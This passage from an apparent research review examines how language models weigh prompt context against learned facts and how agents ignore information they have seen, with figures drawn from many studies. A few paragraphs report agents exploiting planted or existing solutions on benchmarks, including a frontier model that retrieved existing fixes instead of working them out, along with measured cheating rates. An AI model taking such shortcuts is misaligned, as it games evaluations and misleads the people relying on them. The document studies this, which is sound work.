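where p is accuracy. For almost any curve on which accuracy rises steadily with the reward from 50%, we can find a φ that satisfies this equation. The cost can therefore fit Dean and Neligh's rise from 67% to 75%, but it could equally have fitted a rise to 99%. An experiment of this kind can be used to estimate φ, but only a different task can test it.

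Dean and Neligh's estimates show that it may be hard to apply an information cost estimated in one task to another. One of their models raises the mutual information in each neighbourhood to a power. The best-fitting power was 4.23 in the experiment that varied rewards and 0.94 in the experiment that varied similarity. Either estimate would have been a poor guide to the other, although the participants were different and the second estimate may be imprecise because the reward never changed.

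A theory that allows any information cost predicts even less. In the experiment with different rewards, it predicts only that people use their information well and that their accuracy never falls as the reward rises.

The same problem arises with networks as with the manager who set wages if a researcher can assign each feature its own level of difficulty. To make a prediction, the researcher has to measure how hard each feature is to extract before seeing which features the trained network uses.

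There are two promising ways to measure how hard a feature is to extract. One is to test how easily a linear formula can read the feature from a network's hidden activity before training. Hermann and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which networks received two equally predictive features and usually came to represent the one that had been easier to read this way. The learning speeds that Lim and colleagues study could also serve as a measure, because in very wide networks they depend only on the network's design and the training inputs.

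A researcher could use either measure to quantify how hard each feature is to extract, fit any remaining constants on one dataset, and then predict what a network will ignore on another. Hermann's artificial data come closest to such a test. The experimenters set the scale of each feature themselves and predicted that networks would favour the larger one, but they did not predict by how much.

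## Language models weighing the prompt against learned knowledge

A language model can answer many questions without evidence in its prompt because it stored facts in its weights during training. When the prompt contradicts one of these facts, the model has to weigh the prompt against what it learned. The logit rule seems to describe this weighing well, since it adds evidence to a default in log-odds.

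### Persuasion and susceptibility

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two measures of how much a prompt changes a model's answers. Let q be a question, c a context (text placed before the question) and a an answer. The persuasion score of a context is

ψ(c,q) = Σₐ p(a|c,q) ln [p(a|c,q) / p(a|q)]

where p(a|q) is the probability of the answer averaged over all contexts. The score is the KL divergence of the answers after this context from that average. The susceptibility of a question is its average persuasion score:

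χ(q) = Σ_c p(c)·ψ(c,q) = I(C;A|q)

This is the mutual information between contexts and answers. It is also the quantity penalized in Sims's theory, if the context is the state and the answer is the action.

For example, a model might answer one question about the capital of Slovenia and another about the capital of an invented country. Each question has two possible answers, A and B, and half of the contexts support each answer.

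| | Slovenia | Invented country |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A with no context | 99% | 50% |
| Probability of A after a context supporting A | 99.9% | 90% |
| Probability of A after a context supporting B | 91.7% | 10% |
| Average over contexts | 95.8% | 50% |
| Persuasion score of a context supporting A | 0.038 nats | 0.37 nats |
| Persuasion score of a context supporting B | 0.016 nats | 0.37 nats |
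| Susceptibility | 0.027 nats | 0.37 nats |

The question about the invented country is about 14 times as susceptible as the one about Slovenia. The persuasion score compares each context with the average over contexts, half of which support B. For Slovenia, the context supporting A therefore has the higher score, even though it hardly changes the answer the model would give without any context.

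Du and colleagues applied these measures to six open Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They asked questions about 122 kinds of fact, such as a country's official language. For each kind, they used 50 real entities, 50 invented ones and 600 short contexts. They used next-token probabilities to approximate the probabilities of whole answers.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions, and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. The effect generally grew with model size, and the smallest model showed no significant difference. Susceptibility also tended to be lower for entities that often appeared near the answer in the training text, but the rank correlation was weak (−0.23).

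### A faster estimate

Measuring susceptibility this way requires running the model once for every context. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates it without contexts, from how sharply the answer probabilities respond to small changes in the question's numerical representation. This was 70 times faster than using 256 contexts. On open questions, the estimate's rank correlation with the original measure ranged from 0.37 to 0.78 across 14 models.

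Real and invented entities were about equally susceptible under the faster measure, but real ones were slightly less susceptible under the original one. The original measure seems more trustworthy here because the faster one assumes that a context acts like a small random change, and adding a whole sentence is not a small one.

Liu and colleagues also found that larger models were no less susceptible. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised average susceptibility from 0.34 to 0.57 nats in LLaMA-2-7B, but only from 0.37 to 0.39 in LLaMA-3-8B.

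However, most of the contexts in these experiments did not mention the entity in the question. For the Pythia and GPT-2 models, only 8 of the 256 did. A context that makes up 1/256 of the sample can have a persuasion score of at most ln 256, or 5.5 nats, so those eight can contribute at most 0.17 nats to susceptibility. These models' average susceptibility on open questions was between 0.51 and 0.62 nats, so about two-thirds or more of it must have come from contexts about other entities. Susceptibility here mostly measures how easily irrelevant text distracts a model, which could explain why it did not fall with size.

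### Prompts that contradict a learned fact

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models with prompts that directly contradict learned knowledge, such as a statement that London is the capital of Poland followed by a question about Poland's capital. Larger models gave the learned answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on learned knowledge. This is partly because small models know less. For example, GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not say who wrote the books even without a contradiction. But the correlation was still 0.48 for capitals, which most of the models knew. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) also reports that models rely more on learned knowledge when they are larger or more confident, both in answering questions and in writing code.

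Fine-tuning had no consistent effect on how often models gave the learned answer. Compared with the base models, the fine-tuned Qwen3 models gave it 13 percentage points less often, and the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models gave it 21 points more often. The reasoning versions of Ministral-3 gave it 5 points less often, but Fouilhé and colleagues limited every answer to ten tokens, so this result is weak evidence of how models behave when they can reason first.

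Phrasing mattered more. Qwen3-14B never gave the learned capital when the prompt used an ordinary question, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country. When the prompt repeated the false statement once, every Pythia model accepted it in 85% to 97% of cases. The repetition adds almost no information, so under invariance it should make almost no difference.

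*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five larger models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works. Each prompt included one sentence that gave a different answer. In the first condition, the sentence came before the question. In the second, the model had already answered the question in an earlier turn. In the third, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge instead of the document. The table shows how often the models adopted the sentence's answer, first for the least popular third of topics and then for the most popular third.

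| Model | Sentence alone | After the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100%, 99% | 95%, 72% | 12%, 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99%, 99% | 95%, 71% | 12%, 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97%, 97% | 96%, 95% | 12%, 3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97%, 94% | 64%, 43% | 77%, 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95%, 72% | 85%, 54% | 56%, 27% |

When given only the sentence, four of the five models nearly always accepted it, however popular the topic. Popularity mattered more when the models had first given their own answer. Some of their resistance to the sentence may have come from that answer, which was now part of the prompt, rather than from learned knowledge. Without any context, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many trials they had no correct knowledge to rely on.

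The instruction had by far the largest effect. This fits rational inattention, because the instruction changes which answer is rewarded and so whether the sentence is relevant. But an agent with unlimited attention would respond to the instruction too.

How changeable a fact is may be a better guide than its popularity to whether the prompt will persuade a model, as it was in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026). Jeripity Venkata measured change by the number of edits to each topic's database entry and found no such effect for the mostly stable facts in these questions. Models in *Task Matters* (2025) relied more on their own knowledge when the passage was less plausible. Both patterns are sensible, because a remembered fact is less reliable if it may since have changed, and an implausible passage is weaker evidence.

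### What a Bayesian with free information would do

The probabilities for Slovenia and the invented country in the first table are those of an agent with unlimited attention. It reads every context in full, treats each one as 90% likely to be right, and applies Bayes' rule. A context therefore multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by nine. For Slovenia, the odds on the right answer start at 99 to 1 and become 891 to 1 if the context supports it or 11 to 1 if the context contradicts it. For the invented country, the odds start even and become 9 to 1 in favour of whichever answer the context supports.

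This agent has a susceptibility of 0.027 nats on one question and 0.37 on the other, even though it ignores nothing. So lower susceptibility for well-known entities does not show rational inattention. Susceptibility measures how much information reaches the answer, and weak evidence should have little effect on an already strong belief.

Varying the reward for a correct answer could distinguish the two explanations. If the reward were ten times larger, a rationally inattentive model should use more of the context, whereas a Bayesian model would already be using all of it. None of the experiments on prompts and learned knowledge described above varied the reward in this way.

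Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, set out the Bayesian decision for cases where the context and the model's knowledge give different answers. The log-odds that the context is right, and not the model, are

ln(ρ_c/ρ_m) + ln [P(E | context right) / P(E | model right)]

where ρ_c and ρ_m are how often each source is right when they conflict, and E is the evidence about this particular case. A rule such as "always follow the context" ignores the first term. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, that rule averages 0.8 where 90% of contexts are right and −0.4 where only 30% are. In the second case, declining to answer would be better.

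Pham and Tran tested this by replacing the context of some questions with a false one. On questions that the models answered correctly without a context, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was right only 8% of the time after a false context, and Llama-3.1-8B only 12%. A Bayesian could behave this way if it thought contexts were almost always right. But when the models first wrote notes from their learned knowledge, in a system that also estimated how reliable each note was, these figures rose to 67% and 32%. Some of the gain comes from the reliability estimates, which Pham and Tran trained on similar questions. The rest suggests that the models had useful knowledge that they did not use while reading the context.

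### Three things called a prior

To test whether evidence and default add in log-odds, we have to know which "prior" an experiment measures. Researchers use the word for three different things:

- A stored fact is something in the model's weights, such as that Ljubljana is the capital of Slovenia. A model can have a stored fact and fail to use it.
- A prior belief is about the world. Before reading any context, the Bayesian above is 99% sure that the capital is Ljubljana.
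- A default action probability is about the agent's own answers. For the same Bayesian, the default for "Ljubljana" is 95.8%.

The default is lower than the belief because the experimenter supplied more contradictions than the Bayesian expected. If 89% of the contexts had supported Ljubljana, as the Bayesian expected, the default and the belief would both be 99%. An experimenter can therefore change the default without changing the stored fact or the belief.

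The logit rule adds evidence to the default, whereas Bayes' rule adds it to the belief. Experiments on language models usually use the model's answers without context rather than measuring the default or the belief directly. These answers reflect the model's stored facts and are probably closer to the belief.

### Do evidence and prior add in log-odds?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested additivity by changing evidence and prior separately. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, after showing it up to 128 examples of answers that fitted a certain personality. They also shifted the model towards or away from that personality by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity, which they interpret as changing its prior. Their formula for the log-odds of an answer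 that fits the personality is

a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the size of the internal shift, N is the number of examples, and the other four letters are fitted constants. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities at shifts not used for fitting. The two influences did add, although each further example counted for less than the one before. But additivity is just what the costless Bayesian predicts too, so it cannot show that the model pays for information.

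A stricter test is whether the model gives its prior full weight. If evidence only adds a fixed amount to the prior log-odds, a graph of the new log-odds against the old should have a slope of 1. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured this slope on arithmetic problems. They recorded the probabilities a model gave to the correct answer and several wrong ones, then showed it a message from a user or a software tool proposing one of the wrong answers. They compared the log-odds of that wrong answer relative to the correct one before and after the message.

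The relation was nearly a straight line in all nine models, but its slope was only 0.20 to 0.65. If one wrong answer started out ten times as likely as another, its odds when a message proposed it would still be ten times the other's at a slope of 1, but only 2.5 times at a slope of 0.4.

The models thus gave their prior too little weight, which is the opposite of what an information cost would do. In the example of sound and faulty parts, a prior belief of 0.7 led to a default of 0.763, because an agent facing an information cost leans towards the answer it already expects. The agent's log-odds were about 1.4 times as sensitive to the prior belief as a Bayesian's. If a model's unaided answers reflect its beliefs, a mutual-information cost should therefore push the slope above 1 in a problem of this kind.

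A Bayesian could have a slope below 1 if it expected others to make the same mistakes it does. A message proposing a wrong answer that the model found likely would then be weaker evidence, because the source would also be likely to make that error. Kawada and Kellis's benchmark treats the source's errors as unrelated to the model's expectations. But the slope was lower for tools than for users in every model, and shared errors should produce the opposite pattern, since a calculator seems less likely than a person to share the model's errors. Gemma-4-E4B had a slope of 0.60 for a user's message and zero for a tool's, so its earlier preference among the wrong answers had no effect once a tool proposed one.

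The same problem arises when evidence arrives in stages. If each message reduces the weight a model gives to earlier information, a second message should weaken the effect of the first, and the order of the messages should matter. Kawada and Kellis report both effects. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reviews earlier research which also found that models discount older evidence but approach the Bayesian answer given enough observations.

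How much evidence counts also depends on its form. One head in two coin tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest that the next toss has a 50% chance of heads. For a Bayesian who starts by treating every possible chance of heads as equally likely, one more head raises the first estimate to 60% but the second only to 51%. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this difference to measure the weight of evidence. They gave nine open models a set of tosses, added new tosses, and calculated how many new tosses the old evidence was worth.

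A Bayesian would count 64 old tosses as 64 new ones. The models counted them as 20 to 53 when the prompt listed them one by one, and as 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. This difference violates invariance, since the list and the totals contain the same information about the coin. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than one with 8 billion. But reasoning can remove most of the violation. When the models first wrote the totals into the context while reasoning, they counted the 64 tosses as 58 to 67 in either format.

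### When the right answer is an unlikely string

In all these conflicts the evidence is uncertain, so a Bayesian has good reason to give its prior some weight. In a deterministic task, such as forming an acronym from a list of words, the input fully determines the answer, so the prior should not matter. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that language models would do better on such tasks when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, because they had learned by predicting internet text. Tests on models of the time confirmed this.

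The logit rule implies a similar effect. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and λ is 0.2. The reward then multiplies the odds of the right answer by e⁵, or about 148. If the right answer is by default ten times as likely as its only rival, the model picks it 99.9% of the time. If it is by default only a hundredth as likely, the model picks it 60% of the time.

But under rational inattention, the default should suit the task. If every acronym were equally likely to be the right answer, an optimal agent would have no reason to prefer common words. The theory can explain the effect only by assuming that the model has a mistaken prior from ordinary text, which it allows.

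A Bayesian reasoner with unconstrained processing would not make these errors, because conclusive evidence outweighs any prior that gives the correct answer a nonzero probability. The errors are therefore better evidence of a limit on processing than susceptibility or knowledge conflicts are. But they don't show that the limit is a penalty on mutual information, because a model that made small random mistakes in its calculation, and then corrected for them using its knowledge of likely text, would produce the same pattern.

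OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did much better on these tasks but still showed the effect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1 was more accurate on likely examples and used fewer "thinking tokens" on them. Models have improved greatly since then, and a model that gets every answer right can't show the effect in its accuracy.

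A policy that always gives the right answer could still show the influence of its default in the length of its reasoning. Such a policy's divergence from the default is ln(1/P(a)), where P(a) is the default probability of the right answer. If thinking takes longer the further a choice is from the default, as Wu and Sims assume for human reaction times, the number of thinking tokens should rise steadily with this divergence. An experimenter could test this by giving a current model tasks that take the same steps but have answers with different default probabilities.

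## Language-model agents that find information and do not use it

A language-model agent repeatedly runs a command or a search, reads the result and chooses what to do next. It can miss useful information by not looking for it, but it can also read useful information and not use it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues found in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) that agents often ignore information they have read, even when it is the complete solution to their task.

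### Solutions left in plain sight

The researchers added solutions to three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench has command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Verified has real bugs from software projects, and AppWorld has everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as sending messages. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. On AppWorld, it was a command described in its help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

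The agents ran on gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning fine-tuned on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench. Each agent attempted every task ten times. The last column is the share of runs that used the solution divided by the share that saw it.

| Benchmark | Model | Saw the solution | Used it | Used it after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% |
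| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench | Fine-tuned Cohere model | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 18% |
| SWE-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench | Fine-tuned Cohere model | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | Fine-tuned Cohere model | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |

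Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore most of the solutions they find. This holds for seven rows in the table, but on Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 and the Cohere model used nearly two-thirds of the solutions they found.

The true rates of use could be lower, because "used" means only that the agent ran a command containing the solution's name. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b ran such a command in 17% of runs, yet its success rate rose only from 45.9% to 46.9%. If the solution had made all of those runs succeed, the rate would have risen by about nine points, assuming they would otherwise have succeeded at the average rate.

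### What changed the rate

The researchers ran gpt-oss-120b at three levels of reasoning effort. In this table, "success" is the success rate on the original benchmark, without a planted solution.

| Reasoning effort | Terminal-Bench: success | Terminal-Bench: used after seeing | AppWorld: success | AppWorld: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18.8% | 17.7% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Medium | 27.5% | 36.7% | 28.8% | 0% |
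| High | 44.5% | 45.7% | 40.5% | 0.5% |

If more reasoning makes information easier to use, the Terminal-Bench results fit the prediction that a lower λ leads an agent to use inputs it had ignored. But the agent's potential gain from a solution also changes. An agent that usually fails has the most to gain, so at a fixed λ it should use solutions more often than an agent that usually succeeds. On Terminal-Bench, the agent used them least when it had the most to gain. On AppWorld at low effort, it failed 97% of tasks and could have solved nearly all of them with one command, which it never ran. The theory can fit these results only if λ falls steeply with reasoning on Terminal-Bench and stays high on AppWorld, and it doesn't explain why λ would behave this way.

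Adding a file-editing tool on SWE-Bench made agents less likely to use a solution they had seen, with both models and both scaffolds tested (scaffolds are the programs that pass commands and results between a model and its environment). With gpt-oss-120b in the SWE-agent scaffold, the rate of use fell from 18% to 9%. The tool also raised this agent's ordinary success rate from 5.8% to 50.8%, so seeing a solution could improve its results much less, and a rationally inattentive agent should use it less.

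However, the same model in the other scaffold, Terminus, already succeeded 45.9% of the time without the editing tool, and it also used 18% of the solutions it saw. The agent that succeeded 5.8% of the time had much more to gain from a solution but was no more likely to use one. Engländer and colleagues suggest instead that an editing tool triggers a learned routine of editing straight away. Among agents that used the solution, the median step of first use was similar with the tool (18) and without it (15), so the tool seems to prevent use rather than delay it.

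The effect of fine-tuning was less consistent. Narrow training reduced the use of discovered solutions on AppWorld, but not on Terminal-Bench or SWE-Bench. On AppWorld, a Cohere model fine-tuned on AppWorld tasks used about 4% of the solutions it saw, compared with 7% for the version trained on the broader Terminal-Bench tasks. On Terminal-Bench, both versions used about 63% of the solutions they saw, and the AppWorld version had a lower overall rate only because it found fewer of them. On SWE-Bench, a version trained on similar bug-fixing tasks used 23% of the solutions it saw, compared with 16% for the Terminal-Bench version.

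Prompts had a large effect. The 37% figure for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench comes from a prompt that told it to investigate every file it found. With the basic prompt, the figure was 23%. It rose to 53% when a message at the moment of discovery asked whether anything the agent had observed could be relevant, and to 95% when the task description told the agent to find and run the file.

The solution file's name hardly affected how often agents used it. On SWE-Bench, they used a file called SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md in 7% of runs and one called SOLUTION.sh in 8%. Invariance implies this result, though such an explicit name should probably have made some difference to any agent that read it. Encrypting the solution and leaving instructions for decrypting it reduced use on Terminal-Bench from 37% to 20%. This drop doesn't clearly violate invariance, because decryption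 takes extra commands that could go wrong, and under the theory such extra work can reduce use.

### Why agents pass over the answer

Can rational inattention explain such extreme neglect? It can if planted solutions were rare enough in the agent's prior belief. Let ε be the prior probability that a task comes with a solution, G the gain in success from using it, and c the loss from trying to use one that isn't there. By the condition for unused actions, an agent should never try to use a solution if

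ε·exp(G/λ) + (1 − ε)·exp(−c/λ) ≤ 1

Suppose one task in a million comes with a solution, G is 0.6 and c is 0.01. At λ = 0.05, the left side is 0.98, so the agent should ignore solutions completely. At λ = 0.04, it is about 4, so the agent should sometimes use them. Even when λ is low, it can be optimal to ignore solutions this valuable if they are rare enough.

But solutions may never have appeared in training, and the theory makes no prediction about states with a prior probability of zero. Engländer and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. In the demonstrations used for fine-tuning, the result of each command usually fits the expert's plan, so a model learns to look for expected results and gets no practice noticing others. These agents may have learned to ignore surprises because training contained so few, much as robot policies learned to ignore instructions that were redundant in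 training. Three attempts to fix this with different fine-tuning data did not raise the rate.

A habit and a low prior could produce the same behaviour in one experiment. However, a larger reward for success should eventually make a rationally inattentive agent use the solution, while a fixed habit would not change. The comparisons above seem to favour habit, but reasoning effort, tools and scaffolds varied along with the stakes, so a better test would vary only the reward.

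An agent might also notice a planted answer and decide that using it would be cheating. To look for deliberate refusals, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read the agents' reasoning in the three steps after each discovery. GLM-4.7 found no cases in which an agent suspected a trap, and an agent said it preferred its own approach in at most 4.9% of cases. On SWE-Bench, the reasoning didn't mention the solution in more than 96% of cases. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution in about half of the cases where it didn't use it, usually in passing.

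This makes deliberate refusal unlikely as the main explanation, but doesn't exclude it. The classifier had no category for thinking that the solution was improper to use, and a reluctance learned in training might not appear in written reasoning. The 95% rate under direct instructions doesn't rule out refusal either, because the instructions both drew attention to the file and gave permission to use it. The message asking what might be relevant is better evidence against refusal, because it raised the rate by 16 points without mentioning the solution.

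These models are well behind the current frontier, and newer agents may be more likely to notice such files. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), the coding company Cursor reported that one frontier model had retrieved an existing fix instead of working one out for most of the bugs it solved. Blocking access to the web and to the project's history lowered its score substantially. Such agents do use existing solutions, but they went looking for many of them, which is different from reacting to one they happen to see.

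Some newer models rarely take improper shortcuts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs across 25 scenarios in November 2026. A low cheating rate could mean that the model declined a shortcut or that it failed to see it, so an experiment like this one on a current model should use clearly legitimate information, such as a colleague's notes on the same bug.

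### Correct memories that agents did not act on

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested agents that needed facts from earlier sessions, such as a refund that a customer had agreed to. In the hardest tasks, the fact changed between sessions and the agent had to act on the latest version. One memory system retrieved past text whose meaning resembled the current request. It gave an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini the correct value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them, an "ignore rate" of 45%.

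With 55 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 33% and 58%. The measured rate is also likely to be an overestimate, because a person who checked 100 of the automatic judgements of whether an agent had used a value disagreed with seven, and in all seven the agent had used it.

The retrieved text often contained both the old value and the new one, with nothing to show which was newer. Even an agent that attended perfectly to both would have to guess, and would be right half the time. The 55% that Mishra and Mishra observed is close to that, so much of the apparent neglect may be reasonable uncertainty. When the memory system replaced old values with new ones, agents usually acted correctly.

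Tasks that required several unchanged facts are better evidence of neglect. Even when it had complete transcripts of earlier sessions, the agent failed to use every fact it needed in up to half of cases, depending on the domain. Mishra and Mishra observed that it tended to act on the facts closest to the wording of the request.

They also found that, given complete transcripts, three other models always acted on the updated refund, but Claude Opus 4.8 did so only 75% of the time. In the remaining cases it quoted the right amount but deliberately refused to pay because it couldn't confirm that anyone had authorised the change. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded every time. By the report's definition, Opus didn't ignore the amount, since a different amount or a supervisor's approval might well have changed its action. An experimenter who measured only whether Opus paid would have missed that it had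 taken the amount into account.

### Information inside the model that does not reach the choice

An agent's network may still contain information that the agent has read but doesn't use. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in three open models. In a task called Grid, the agent had to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 map, discovering obstacles as it moved. In WebShop, it had to buy a product that matched a description. For each decision, the researchers worked out which available action was better, then trained a linear probe, a simple formula for predicting the answer from the network's hidden activity.

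The probe was right and the agent wrong in 34% to 58% of decisions in Grid and 40% to 44% in WebShop. The reverse happened in under 2% in Grid and 8% to 13% in WebShop. In WebShop, the agents chose the better of two products only 49% to 55% of the time, which is about chance, while the probe was right at least 80% of the time.

A probe can find information that the network has no way of using. The researchers trained this probe on correct answers, which the agent never received, so the probe might have combined facts about the map in a way that the network did not. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden activity had little consistent effect on the agent's choices. But a change based on how the activity naturally varies with the value of an action did have a consistent effect. In Grid, it raised the smallest model's success rate from 14% to 30%. At least some information about value was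 therefore in a form that could influence decisions.

This gap matters because rational inattention penalizes the information in the action, not the information the network represents. A network might lose information while reading its input, comparing its options, or turning that comparison into an action. The theory makes the same predictions in all three cases, so a good fit to an agent's behaviour would not show where the loss occurs.

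The location does affect what a pseudo-cost could be. If representing information were what carried the cost, an agent would not work out which action was better and then ignore the answer. If these agents behave as if information has a cost, that cost probably arises after the network has compared its options. The location also affects the remedy, because presenting the evidence more clearly would do little for an agent that already ranks its options correctly. The success of steering doesn't rule out a pseudo-cost, since an agent that limits its use of information to avoid such a cost always gives up some reward.

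The same gap appears in decisions about whether to look something up. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would fail a task without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probes ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Yet the models called tools even on easy tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 of them. The researchers then used the probe's prediction to write the first sentence of each response, such as a statement that no tool was needed. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%.

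### Whether agents stop looking when it stops being worthwhile

An unnecessary call wastes money and time, so an agent should keep making calls only while the expected gain exceeds the cost. This differs from Sims's problem because the cost of a call doesn't depend on how much it reveals. In MI-SARSA, by contrast, the penalty grew with how much the agent's actions depended on what it saw. But any theory of costly information predicts that raising the cost will first eliminate the calls that help least.

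Sun and colleagues tested this by telling models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly. Llama-3.3-70B responded much as a rational agent would. It made 0.51 fewer calls per easy task but only 0.34 fewer per hard task, and its accuracy hardly changed. Qwen3-4B also skipped calls it needed, and its accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points per skipped call on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. However, the prompt didn't say how expensive the tools were, so a model that assumed they were very expensive might have been right to skip those calls.

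Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, set an exact penalty for gathering information. In their simplest task, one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can choose a box at once or first check whether a box contains the prize, but each check multiplies the final reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. If the most likely box has a probability above γ, the agent should choose it immediately, because checking first would yield at most γ. Otherwise, the researchers' rule is to check the most likely box.

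That rule is a good approximation, but it isn't always optimal with three boxes. Suppose their probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, and γ is 0.65. Choosing the most likely box immediately earns 0.6 on average. Checking that box first, then choosing the second most likely if the first is empty, finds the prize 90% of the time but earns only 0.65 × 0.9, or 0.585, on average.

When the prompt gave the probabilities, the small model Qwen3-8B followed the rule in 94% of cases if it could reason before acting, but in only 20% if it could not. Reasoning therefore made a large difference to how well the model used the probabilities. When it could reason but didn't have the probabilities, it followed the rule in 23% of cases. This is not evidence of poor stopping, since no agent can follow the rule without knowing the probabilities.

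In a more realistic task, Ding and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent to read a data file whose format it didn't know. The filename gave some indication of the likely format, and the agent could test one feature of the format at a time or try running its code. Each test and each run reduced the reward by an amount that varied between tasks. Training reduced the average number of tests from 2.7 to 2.1, but the agent still followed a fixed routine of always testing before its first run, even when two runs reduced the reward no more than one test did. When the researchers added estimated probabilities for each format to the prompt, the agent adjusted its behaviour to the penalties and received slightly more reward.

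Agents also keep searching after recognising that the searches aren't helping. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. When asked, the agents called the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one of 284 questions, although it got 114 right when the researchers made it answer at that point.

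The basic prompt didn't mention a search limit or a price, so continuing to search might have seemed reasonable. Zhang and colleagues therefore told the agents about both. Each search cost 0.05, and a correct answer was worth 1. A rational agent would stop once another search was unlikely to raise its chance of success by five percentage points, but three small models still searched until the limit. Qwen3-32B partly took its judgements into account when deciding whether to stop. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question, and the price changed when it stopped searching, but it still didn't take into account whether the results had been useful.

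More capable models may do better. With no price mentioned, Claude Sonnet 5 was somewhat more likely to stop after a longer run of useless results. Even so, it used all its searches on 45% of the questions where it had seen five useless results in a row.

### When looking removes an option

Looking can also do harm that a penalty per search doesn't capture. Zhang (2026) tested this in *Seen Is Set in Stone* with stories about time travel. An agent can read records of the past, then travel back and change one thing, but it can't change anything that a record has shown to be true. In one story, a dance needs a dragon's head that had a 70% chance of being left behind. If the agent goes back without checking and puts the head on the van, the dance is certain to have it. If the agent first looks at a photo of where the head was, there is a 70% chance that the photo shows it was left behind, in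 which case the agent can no longer move it. Looking at the photo first therefore cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

In Sims's theory, information may not be worth the attention it takes, but it never removes an action. Here, reading a record can remove one, so the agent has to treat reading as an action with consequences. The table gives the results for 30 stories that each contained a harmful record. The last column shows how often the agent read the harmful record when every record carried a note that reading it could make some changes impossible.

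| Model | Read the harmful record | Success | Read it despite a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% | Not reported here |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% | 1% |
| Best possible | 0% | 91% | 0% |

The Claude models and GPT-6 Luna played almost perfectly when reading had no consequences, and seemed to understand the rule. After a harmful record blocked a change they needed, they nearly always abandoned the change or said it would fail. They also usually read the records they needed, so they were not reading indiscriminately.

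The note appeared on both harmful and harmless records without identifying which were harmful, so the models must have worked out the difference themselves. A single reminder in the rules was much less effective, removing only a third to a half of the harmful reads. In one reply, Haiku correctly estimated a 60% chance of success if it travelled at once. It also recognised that reading a photo could make success impossible, but it read the photo without working out that doing so first would lower its chance to 30%.
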